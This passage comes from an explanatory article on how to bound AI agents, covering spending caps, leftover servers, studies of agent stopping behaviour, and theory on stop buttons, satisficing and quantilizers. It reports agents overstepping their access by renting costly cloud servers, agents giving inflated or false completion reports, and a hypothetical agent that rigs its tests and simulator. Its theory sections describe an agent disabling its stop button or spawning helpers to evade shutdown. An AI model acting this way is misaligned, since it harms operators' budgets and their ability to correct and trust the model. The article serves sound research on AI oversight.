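The records also help set the caps. AWS says that if runs often reach their limits, the tasks may need a tighter scope, and that limits that never take effect are a sign that the specification should be looser. The second point seems wrong for a hard limit. A cap that normal runs never reach does no harm, and raising it only makes the rare bad run more expensive.

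### What outlives the run

Work that an agent started can continue after the agent's loop ends. A helper on another machine may not detect that its parent has stopped. If the agent has scheduled a job that starts a new run every hour, each with its own $5 budget, those runs can cost up to $120 a day after the original run ends.

An agent that stops partway also leaves its unfinished changes in place. If it is renaming a function in 40 files and stops after 25, the program no longer works. Coding agents can avoid this by working on a separate copy, which a person then accepts or discards as a whole. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so it makes sense to leave them until the rest of the work has succeeded.

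For everything else, the harness needs a list of what the agent has started so that it can shut those things down. It should add each item to the list before creating it. If it creates a server first and stops before listing it, the server can be left running with no record of it.

#### The rented servers

The second incident began on 9 May 2026, when an agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026) quotes the request in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a participant's account. The agent's user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's key to the user's AWS account would expire.

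InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. The agent then applied the same setup template several times, creating another copy of the whole system each time. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

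The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. According to InfoQ, the operator found out from the charge to their card. Billing data can be up to a day late, so an alert based on spending would not have helped much.

Most of the caps in this section wouldn't have helped either. The money went on servers, which a budget for model use doesn't count. A step cap would have needed to be very low, because applying the template takes one tool call and creates several servers. The key's expiry date was a kind of time limit, but a full week at the same rate would have cost about $46,000. Even then, an expired key would only have prevented the agent from renting more servers, and those already running would have stayed on.

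A limit on what the agent's account could rent would have worked. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account with a rule that blocks expensive types of server. With that rule, the agent's first request would have failed. The agent might have rented many small servers instead, but 100 of them at $5 a month each would have cost only about $17 a day, and a limit on the number of servers would have reduced that further.

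An expiry time on each server would limit the loss if the agent stopped and nobody cleaned up. Like a watchdog timer, it would shut the server down after two hours unless the harness renewed the expiry time. At the average rate of about $270 an hour, the loss would have been roughly $540. The agent must not be able to renew the expiry time, or an agent stuck in a loop could keep the servers running.

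The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have picked a smaller server, but the block on expensive servers would have worked with either agent.

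## How well AI agents judge when to stop

In 2026, researchers tested in several ways whether better agents know when to stop, with mixed results. Agents easily recognise when a tool has stopped helping, but most keep using it. Older models often misreport their progress partway through a task. Some newer models rarely do, but they are slow to report that they have finished.

### Reporting how far a task has got

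Wang and colleagues, who surveyed how agent frameworks end a run, also tested whether models can tell how far a task has progressed. They used 114 simulated support calls in which an agent helped a customer with a phone problem. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulation and checked what the agent had changed.

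Four of the eleven models that ran the full set usually left the tag out. The table shows the share of correct tags for four generations of OpenAI models.

| Model, oldest first | Before acting | Partly done | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

For the last two models, the researchers first removed extra formatting the models had put around their replies. Without that step, Astra scored zero at every stage, and a harness that looked for the tag in the agreed place would also have missed it.

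Most of the wrong tags partway through a task named a stage that the task had already left. A harness relying on such a tag would keep running, which does little harm. But among the five models that did worst at this point, 10–18% of the well-formed wrong tags marked the task as complete, which would have ended the run too soon.

Astra's mistakes after completion look more like caution than confusion. Of its 135 messages at that stage, 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the fix worked, and Astra tagged none of them as completed. A human technician might also wait for the customer to try the phone before closing the job. Astra also never used the tag in the 18 messages that followed a handover to a human colleague. It was right in 65 of the remaining 75. The researchers detected confirmations by keywords, so the split is approximate. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a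 similar pattern. Both were correct 64% of the time after completion, compared with 95% for Claude and 74% for Gemini partway through.

These models mostly ran with little or no reasoning before each reply, so an agent that reasons more might do better. But asking again doesn't seem to help. In a separate test with scripted tasks, six models had wrongly reported an unfinished task as complete, and repeating the question 820 times produced the same wrong answer every time.

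An agent may also mean something narrower by "completed" than its user does. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the next step and said that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of those models may have meant that nothing was left for them to do. A parent agent should therefore ask what remains of the whole task, not only whether its helper has finished.

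### Letting the harness check the task

Another version of the support calls had no customer, and the agent ended the run by calling a "done" tool. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. In one run, the agent called "done" when the phone's connection was at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. A zero doesn't prove that the agent misjudged its progress, since it may have given up.

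Wang and colleagues then compared ways of ending a run. In each setting, eight models attempted each of 12 two-step tasks six times, for a total of 576 runs.

| What controls the end of the run | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stage tag; a missing tag also ends the run | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| The harness checks the task and tells the agent if it is unfinished | 40.8% | 59.0% |
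| The same, but the harness also tells the agent to use default values for missing details | 81.1% | 18.6% |

A run counts as stalled if the agent wrote to the simulated user instead of acting. In the first setting, missing tags ended 22.7% of runs and false claims of completion ended 1.6%, so the strict format was a bigger problem than bad judgment.

The last two rows differ only in the wording of the harness's message. Telling the agent that it hadn't finished helped little by itself, because the agent still lacked permission to proceed without more information. The simulated user gave that permission in the first two settings, so the fairest comparison is between 53.8% and 81.1%.

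That comparison does not isolate the effect of the stop rule, because only the first setting also included instructions about tags. One model completed 25 percentage points fewer tasks under the second setting than under the first. The eight models did not include any of the newest ones, which might stall less often.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a stricter form of this check. The agent proposes to stop and submits its evidence, and an ordinary program compares that evidence with the task's requirements and a record of tool results that the agent can't alter. An agent that claims the tests passed would have to point to the test run. This prevents unsupported claims, provided someone has written down what the task requires.

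### Continuing with a broken source

A run can also go wrong because the agent doesn't give up. Zhang and colleagues gave agents questions that required facts from two passages, and a tool for searching ten passages. The agent had eight actions per question, including its answer. In some conditions the tool returned passages that belonged to other questions, whether throughout, for the first one to three results, or from the third result onwards.

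After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result was useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not affect what the agent did next.

The agents whose judgments were recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory.

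#### Comparing agents at the same step

Comparing how often agents stop after one useless result and after five doesn't by itself show whether they respond to evidence. Five results take more actions to collect, so an agent that always stopped at the sixth action would appear to be weighing the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One judged all five useless, while the other judged the third useful and the last two useless. The researchers took the rate of answering in cases like the first and subtracted the rate in cases like the second.

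| What the agent's stopping depends on | Difference |
|---|---|
| The step number or the deadline | Zero |
| An unbroken run of useless results | Positive |
| Useful evidence found earlier | Negative |

Without intervention, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found something useful has good reason to answer, so the researchers also estimated the separate effect of each extra useless result. In the three smaller models, each one lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, whereas an agent that used its own judgments would have become more likely to stop.

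#### Why a stated budget moved stops to the deadline

The agents may not have known that their actions were limited. The researchers told them the limit, showed a countdown and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The three smaller models then did answer, but with a failing source, 51–79% of their answers came on the eighth and final action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer came on the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many tool calls and got no more questions right.

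The warning gave the agents a reason to answer before time ran out, and the countdown showed them their last chance to do so, but neither gave them a reason to answer sooner. Waiting until the end is reasonable if searches carry no penalty. But the smaller models still waited when each search reduced their score by 0.05 points, against 1 point for a correct answer. Two more searches of a broken source then lowered the score by 0.1 points and returned nothing.

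Showing the agents a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on that count either. Telling them to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly, and only for some models.

#### Enforcing the rule

The harness then applied the rule itself. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search tools and left only the option to answer. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over a working source and five kinds of failure.

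| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | 59.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | – | 65.3% | – |

The rule helped every model, although Sonnet 5's gain may be chance because it answered only 100 questions. With the rule, models stopped at almost the same point when the budget doubled. Stating the budget often improved accuracy as much as the rule did, and improved it more for Qwen2.5-7B, so the rule's main advantage is that it saves searches. Haiku did about five percentage points better when the researchers stated the budget and a price per search instead of using the rule, but it then answered nearly every question, whatever it had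 found.

The harness may not need the model's assessment of whether a result is useful. A simple program that marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question worked about as well. The program might do worse with a source that fails more subtly, for example by returning out-of-date figures.

The limit of five also suited the test, because sources that recovered did so after at most three failures. When the researchers delayed recovery until after the fifth failure, the rule made the agent give up just before the source recovered, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 21 percentage points. Anyone copying the rule would first need to measure how long their own sources stay broken.

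### Forecasting the remaining cost

An agent that could predict its own costs could ask for more money early, or abandon a hopeless task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on four tasks: solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for facts, fixing bugs in real software, and managing a company's stock and cash. They recorded each run in full, then replayed it and asked the same model at each turn how much more the run would use. The model could answer with a range or say that the run could not succeed within the budget.

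The five models did not forecast well. Even in the best combination of model and task, the true figure fell within the predicted range only half the time. In every combination, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts changed sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. An agent with a $5 budget that predicts failure only at that point can save at most $1 by stopping.

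More capable agents were not much better forecasters. The correlation between task success and budget awareness was about 0.35, which means that one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The paper is inconsistent about whether this figure refers to the cost ranges or the predictions of success, but recalculating both from its results table gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.5, which are still modest. An operator therefore can't assume that the agent that fixes the most bugs will also recognize when it can't succeed.

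#### How many good runs early stopping would end

Lin and colleagues also calculated that having the harness end each run at the model's first "impossible" would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The false alarm counts are per forecast, not per run, so the number of successful runs lost has to be inferred. Of the 562 false alarms, 545 were in the company management task. Each model had 64 successful runs in that task, with ten forecasts per run, so GPT-5.2's 176 false alarms must have come from at least 18 runs.

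| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs, all tasks | Successful company runs ended, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | At least 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | At least 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | At least 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | At least 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | At least 5 |

Losing at least 18 good runs out of 64 is a serious drawback, but the task was somewhat artificial. The researchers set a cash target and resource limits for each recorded run so that exactly half of the runs would succeed, and a model had to guess whether its run would.

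On the other three tasks there were only 17 false alarms in about 7,000 forecasts. Bug fixing had none, and stopping early there saved 7–51% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. If 100 bug-fixing runs cost $2 each, 28 of them fail, and stopping early saves 29% of the cost of the failed runs, the total saving is about $16, which one wrongly abandoned fix could easily cancel. The savings are also slightly overstated because they don't account for the tokens used by the forecasts.

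### Working without a stated budget

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied what coding agents do when nobody mentions a budget. They asked the agents to write programs that play games, including StarCraft II, Civilization and an unpublished dungeon game. Each agent received a description of the game and an empty file, and worked until it chose to stop. The researchers later tested every version of the program on games the agent had not seen.

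If an agent's own tests never showed that it had solved the game, when it stopped depended mostly on which model it used. Claude Haiku 4.5 typically stopped after about 102,000 tokens of new input, and GPT-5.6 Sol after about 1.3 million. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the typical session length varied by no more than 15% between games, although individual sessions varied two- to threefold.

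Huang and Xiao call this length an effective transcript budget, but they fitted it to the results afterwards and don't claim that the model contains any mechanism that measures it. The companies' harnesses may also explain part of the difference between models.

A fixed session length will be wrong for many tasks. In the dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25–40% of a session, and much of the work after that added little. At the harder levels of StarCraft II, long sessions kept producing better programs, so a model that stopped at its usual length might have stopped too soon.

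Some GPT-5.6 Sol sessions on Civilization ran for up to sixteen times the model's usual length after the harness had condensed the transcript dozens of times. One agent worked for about 190 hours and made 50,000 tool calls before someone stopped it, and its program won none of its 16 test games.

The agents' final checks were often weak evidence. In 65 of the 91 dungeon game sessions that the agent chose to end, the last test used only layouts the agent had already tried. A program can pass such a test because the agent has adjusted it to those layouts. Of 21 final claims about performance, 18 were higher than the hidden test score.

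### Stopping too early and too late

Coding agents often keep working longer than they need to. In *Termination Lag* (2026), researchers saved an agent's changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agent's first edit was already correct in 38–82% of the runs that reached a correct fix at some point, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents then kept working, and some broke a working fix. Some of the extra work was justified, because the agents couldn't see the official tests and had to check their fixes in other ways.

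Later steps also cost more. At the earlier rates of 2,000 tokens per step and $2 per million tokens, an agent that finds the right fix at step 10 but stops at step 25 does 83% of its reading after solving the problem, and that 83% costs $1.08.

On longer tasks, agents often stop with most of their time unused. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) covers AutoLab, a benchmark in which agents can submit work for grading and then keep improving it. In 65.6% of runs the agent ended the work itself, typically after using 32% of its budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after 21%. Nearly all the agents that stopped said they had finished, and only 3.4% mentioned time.

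These agents were also more likely to stop soon after an improvement, although an agent should stop when its work is no longer improving. This was apparently because they stopped after handing in work. Human contractors do the same, but unlike these agents, they usually can't expect a better grade by continuing for another hour.

Reasoning can also lead agents to stop too early. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when its source was broken and its reasoning mode was on, compared with 11% when the mode was off. Stopping early would be efficient if the model based the decision on evidence, but when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real results.

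Stopping too late is usually a less serious mistake than stopping too early, and a cap limits the damage. A cap doesn't prevent early stops, which do little harm at first but can leave someone relying on unfinished work. To prevent them, the harness needs to check whether the task is finished, as it did in Wang and colleagues' most successful setting. Stopping late can be the worse mistake when every extra step can do damage, as with the agent that kept trying to repair a corrupted accounting record.

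Newer models appear to make fewer of the most harmful mistakes. Astra, for example, never marked an unfinished support call as complete. But the improvement is uneven, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both kept working after finding a correct fix.

### Agents that stop well

The best example so far of an agent judging when to stop is GPT-6 Astra in Huang and Xiao's experiments. It ended 14 sessions by itself, each after its own tests had shown that it had solved the game. When a check failed, it always edited the program and tested it again. In the dungeon game, its programs won 97.9% of the hidden tests, and a session took about an hour or less. Claude Fable 5's sessions took between 1.5 and 7.5 hours and cost nearly five times as much, and its programs won 84.8%.

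Astra twice changed the program after its main round of tests and then checked the new version on only one layout. It had solved the game every time it stopped, so these sessions can't show when it would give up on a game it couldn't solve.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without prompting, but it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

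Agents may also stop using a broken source more readily if they have an alternative. When the researchers added a slower backup search tool and suggested using it if the main one didn't help, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. A backup is easy to add, but it doesn't replace the enforced rule, because an agent that keeps using a broken search tool may also keep using a broken backup.

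## Why open-ended tasks are hard to bound

GPT-6 Astra stopped well in games that a program could clearly win or lose. Much of the work people give to agents has no such test. "Improve this company's website" is an open-ended task, meaning that no mechanical test settles in advance when it is complete. It differs in almost every respect from an order to fill a 100-litre tank to 80 litres:

| | Fill the tank to 80 litres | Improve this company's website |
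|---|---|---|
| What the system measures | The volume of water | Sales, page speed, complaints and much else, none of which is the whole goal |
| What counts as done | 80 litres, within the sensor's error | Unclear, because another improvement is always possible |
| Possible harm | An overflow | Lost orders, leaked customer data, false claims and harms nobody has listed |
| Safe state | Inlet valve closed | Perhaps yesterday's version, but customers keep placing orders |

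An engineer can set the tank's limit by working back from the harm, which is an overflow at 100 litres. If the sensor can read 3 litres low and 2 more litres flow in while the valve closes, any trip point below 95 litres prevents an overflow. A technician can then test the valve with real water.

The method fails at its first step for the website because no single quantity has a known value at which harm begins. The owner can still set trip points for particular problems, such as a 2% order failure rate above which the agent is stopped. But if the agent publishes a false claim about a product, the failure rate might not change, and sales might even increase.

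The goal test is also too slow. Suppose the site has 1,000 visitors a day and 2% of them buy something. An edit that raises the share to 2.2% brings in two more orders a day, but chance alone often moves the daily total by four or five. The owner would need sales data from about 40 days before the edit and 40 days after it to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An agent can make hundreds of edits in that time, so it would rely on a quicker stand-in, such as page speed or its own assessment of the design.

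The safe state is only partly safe. Restoring yesterday's version repairs the pages, but doesn't bring back lost customers or recall an email.

Resource caps and stop commands still work, because neither requires anyone to define a good website, but a cap doesn't depend on how much improvement is still possible. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) gives the example of a system that repeatedly revised itself to answer search questions better. Its score levelled off after the first few rounds, but the loop had a fixed budget and continued to round 40. The owner of a website may not even have a score that reliably levels off.

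### Why a resource cap does not cap harm

A $5 spending cap would allow an agent to delete the customer database, since the command takes one step and costs less than a cent. The same cap would cut off an agent that reads every page of the site fifty times and writes a report, even though that work might cost $200 and do no harm beyond the expense.

The harm an agent can do depends mainly on what it can reach and whether anyone can undo the result. If an agent runs a destructive command on a copy of a database, recovery takes a few minutes. Software outside the model can enforce limits on what the agent does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions two examples: Progent, which grants each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose actions are hard to reverse.

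Limits on an agent's actions are easier to define for databases than for text. An agent that improves a website needs permission to publish text, and the permission that lets it correct a delivery date also lets it promise a refund the company can't afford.

An agent may also be able to get resources outside its cap. The agent that rented servers to scan a hobby network spent thousands of dollars outside any budget for model use. Suppose a website agent has a $50 cap but can sign up for online services. If ten cloud companies each offer new customers $300 of free computing, the agent could get $3,000 worth without spending anything. Helpers running on those servers would be outside the original harness, which couldn't count their steps or stop them.

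Income can also weaken a spending cap. If the cap applies to spending minus income, an agent that sells $1,000 of the company's stock can spend $1,050 and stay within a $50 limit. The cap should therefore apply to all outgoing payments. The agent's account also needs limits on what it can sign up for, because a cap on payments doesn't restrict the use of free services.

### Why a modest goal can lead to extreme effort

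The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a goal with a clear end may not make an AI stop. An AI that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might keep recounting them for as long as it has resources.

Soares (2017), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes the same argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. The example is a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become slightly surer. The cauldron might leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

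Suppose a correctly filled tank is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. The agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each further check halves the remaining doubt, because the agent can fix any error it finds, but each check also subtracts 0.001 from the value of the result.

| Check | Added chance of success | Chance of success afterwards | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.004 |
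| 2 | 0.0025 | 99.75% | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 99.875% | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.000625 | 99.9375% | −0.000375 |

The agent stops after three checks because the fourth would cost more than it adds. If checks cost nothing, it never stops, because every check adds something. Even a cost of 0.00001 per check, a hundredth of the original, makes it stop after nine.

Including a penalty for effort therefore prevents endless checking, but it doesn't account for harms the score leaves out. Suppose each check spills water into a neighbour's workshop, and the tank's owner regards each spill as a loss of 0.01. The agent should then make no checks, because the first would gain only 0.005 and lose 0.011 from effort and the spill combined. If the score leaves out the spills, the agent still makes three checks. Its score rises by 0.00575, while the owner ends up 0.02425 worse off.

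Soares adds that a system can have a modest overall goal while one of its parts maximises something else, such as efficient use of memory. Whoever writes the goal for the whole system may not know that the part needs a limit too.

#### Why the agent might resist a stop

The same reasoning applies to the stop button. Suppose the agent sees a 2% chance that someone will press the button before the tank is full. Disabling the button would raise its chance of success by almost 0.02, about four times as much as the first check. Unless the score includes a reason to leave the button alone, a capable agent that maximises the score would disable it.

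Giving the agent a good score for being off once someone presses the button is an obvious fix that can create new problems. If being off is easier than filling the tank, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button. It might also start a helper to fill the tank while the agent itself is officially off.

Another fix is to make the agent's expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so that it gains nothing by influencing the decision. According to Soares, however, such an agent acts as if the chance of a press were zero. It wouldn't sabotage the button, but it would approve a software update that removed the button's code as unused. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that let people switch the agent off, gave it no reason to interfere, and gave it a reason to keep the button working.

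#### How much the goal would have to include

If leaving things out of the score causes the trouble, the designer could try to include everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) works out how much information this might take.

One example is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages occur because sensor readings cross safety thresholds and trigger equipment shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both actions once someone thinks of them, but there are too many possible failures to list.

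The mathematical result concerns an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold, which is no higher than what an untrained system would achieve. An untrained system would be useless here but mostly harmless. To avoid catastrophe, the score must contain at least

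*D*/*p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. *D* is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer or when the agent must do better.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, each with its own set of possible outcomes, of which only one in 1,000 is acceptable. The designer doesn't know which situation will arise, so the score has to favour acceptable outcomes across many of them. If the agent is to succeed half the time, *D* is about 4 bits and *p* is 1/1,000, so the score needs at least 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. With a billion situations, it would need about half a gigabyte, which is still feasible.

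Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitively large information requirement by assuming that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured either number for a real task. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though people routinely generalise from one outcome to others. A second version allows groups of outcomes to have equal value, and they argue that the requirement would probably still be very large. The result gives good reason to distrust a short list of prohibitions, but it doesn't establish that a safe score is impossible in practice.

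There is also a proof that a limited agent can do better than an untrained one even if the score contains very little information. The proof shows that a suitable score and limit exist, but gives developers no way to find them.

### Whether current agents behave this way

All these arguments depend on the agent maximising its expected score, which current language-model agents often don't do. Many stop with most of their time unused, and some keep searching a source they have judged useless.

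*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep going until an external program confirms that they have collected a requested number of valid items. Coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that asked for 50 items, but succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition when asked for 100. An agent too concerned with certainty would have counted again. Newer models may do better, and users usually want this kind of persistence.

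There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) questions the common belief that training a model to maximise a score produces a model that pursues that score, but it predicts that such models will pursue other unintended goals under strong optimisation. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most deployed models don't explicitly maximise anything, and leave open whether those models are safe.

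*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) came close to testing the tank problem directly. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to keep a level near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the level also drifted at random. Both models usually succeeded when they had only one level to manage, which included waiting when the level was too high.

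With two independent levels, both models sometimes pushed one far past its target. In the worst example, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, 20, 25 and so on to a level that was already about 300 above its target of 100, and the level ended 10,978 above the target.

The model was doing very badly by its own score, although its behaviour looks like that of a runaway maximiser. At step 99 it earned 325 points for the amount it added and lost 109,840 for the excess. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that models may copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the instructions. Whatever the cause, the bounded goal in the instructions did not stop this run, but a simple trip point on the measured level, set 20 above the target, would have stopped it at step 10.

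A system can maximise a score even when the model inside it doesn't. A harness that asks for 40 versions of a web page and keeps the one that gets the most clicks is searching for the highest score, even if the model would have stopped after one version. If a misleading headline attracts the most clicks, the harness will select it. Developers therefore need to consider the whole loop when deciding whether the argument applies to their system.

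### Proposed remedies

#### Accepting "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and information search until they find an option that meets their standards, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and suggests judging their decisions, including decisions to stop, by what the agents knew and the resources they had at the time.

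For the tank, the rule might be to stop once success is at least 99% likely. The agent would then make no further checks, even if they used no resources.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, replied in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to change its own code might reach "good enough" most easily by turning itself into a maximiser. On average a maximiser scores at least as well as a satisficer, so it will usually meet the standard too. A reader's comment gives an example in which this is the only way:

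1. An agent will accept any plan that it expects to yield at least 9 paperclips on average.
2. It enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8.
3. If it wins, the host offers 9. If it refuses, it gets 10.
4. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its average is 8.5, which is below its standard.
5. A maximiser would wait for the 10, so its average is 9. The satisficer therefore has a reason to become a maximiser before the game starts.

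The example is contrived. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no particular reason to rewrite itself, so Armstrong goes too far in concluding that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. *Agents that don't become maximisers* also describes a class of agents that generally seem to leave themselves as they are. But a "good enough" standard doesn't rule out extreme plans. If the first acceptable plan the agent finds is extreme, it will use that plan.

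How the target is defined also matters. If the agent needs an *average* of 9 paperclips, it can accept a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making 10,000, because the average is 10. If the score counts no paperclips beyond the ninth, the same plan has an average score of only 0.009 and the agent rejects it. But an agent that maximises this capped score can still raise its expected score by becoming more certain that it has made all nine, so it again has a reason to keep checking endlessly.

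*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tries a version of satisficing on language models. Its method chooses replies that do as well as possible on one measure while meeting a minimum on others, such as harmlessness. Unlike the tank rule, it sets no upper limit on the main measure. The paper leaves open whether the method prevents models from exploiting flaws in a score.

#### Choosing at random from good, ordinary plans

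In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It takes a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human might choose, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of picking from all the plans, and the expected cost of picking from the top 1% is at most 100 times.

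Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for a website, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring plan secretly sells customer data and does 1,000 units of harm.

| How the agent chooses | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 50 | 0.1% | 1 |
| At random from the top 10% | 95 | 1% | 10 |
| At random from the top 1% | 99.5 | 10% | 100 |
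| The highest score | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

The top 10% looks like the best choice here. Moving to the top 1% adds only 4.5 points but makes the harm ten times as likely. A quantilizer may also avoid Armstrong's problem, because building a maximiser would be a bizarre plan for a human, so it would rarely come up.

The main objection is that the method depends entirely on the starting range of plans. *When to use quantilization* explains that it relies on people including their own frequent mistakes in the score. Suppose 5% of human web designers' plans include a fake countdown timer, and the timers raise sales enough to put all those plans in the top 10%. Half of the quantilizer's choices will then include one. The guarantee still holds, since the harm is only ten times as common as before, but customers are worse off.

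Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a human would take each one once in 100 times, a human would cause the disaster once in a million tries. If all three actions rank in the top 10%, an agent that quantilizes each step takes each of them one time in ten and causes the disaster once in 1,000 tries, a thousandfold increase in risk. Choosing the whole plan at once would limit the increase to tenfold, but an agent usually has to see the result of one step before it can plan the next.

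Marklund and colleagues mention that developers often keep a model close to its original version during later training, or stop that training early. Both methods limit how hard the system optimizes for a flawed score, but they also limit how useful it can become.

#### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have also suggested subtracting points when an agent changes its surroundings, so that the designer doesn't have to predict each harm. An agent that loses points for every file it alters has a reason to leave the customer database alone, even if nobody mentioned the database.

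The difficulty is deciding what to count. If an agent loses 0.2 points for each page it alters, it will go ahead with a redesign that changes 40 pages and is worth 10 points, because the penalty is 8. At 0.3 points a page, the penalty is 12 and the agent does nothing. Neither rate accounts for the difference in harm between correcting a spelling on 40 pages and making a single change that breaks the payment page.

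Counting the customers affected would be closer to what the owner cares about, but a successful redesign affects many customers. The designer can exempt intended effects, such as extra sales, but to do so safely they have to list the acceptable ways of increasing sales, and that list can also be incomplete. The method seems more promising for the tank, where the only intended effect is 80 litres of water in one place and almost any other change is unwelcome. In 2017, Soares listed measures of impact among the open research problems.

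#### Goals with a deadline

A goal can also include a deadline, which removes the agent's reason to continue past it, whereas a time cap stops the run from outside. If the score depends only on the tank's level at 6 p.m., the agent has no reason to guard the tank after that. If each check takes five minutes, the agent can make at most 12 in the last hour, even if checks carry no penalty.

When a task has a deadline, anything that happens afterward doesn't count toward the goal. An agent with the goal of raising sales by Friday could offer every product at 60% off, and the company would still be losing money on those orders the following week. With a later deadline, more of the consequences would count, but the agent would have a reason to act for longer. A deadline also doesn't limit how much a fast agent does before it, so the task needs other limits too.

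### Where to put the bounds

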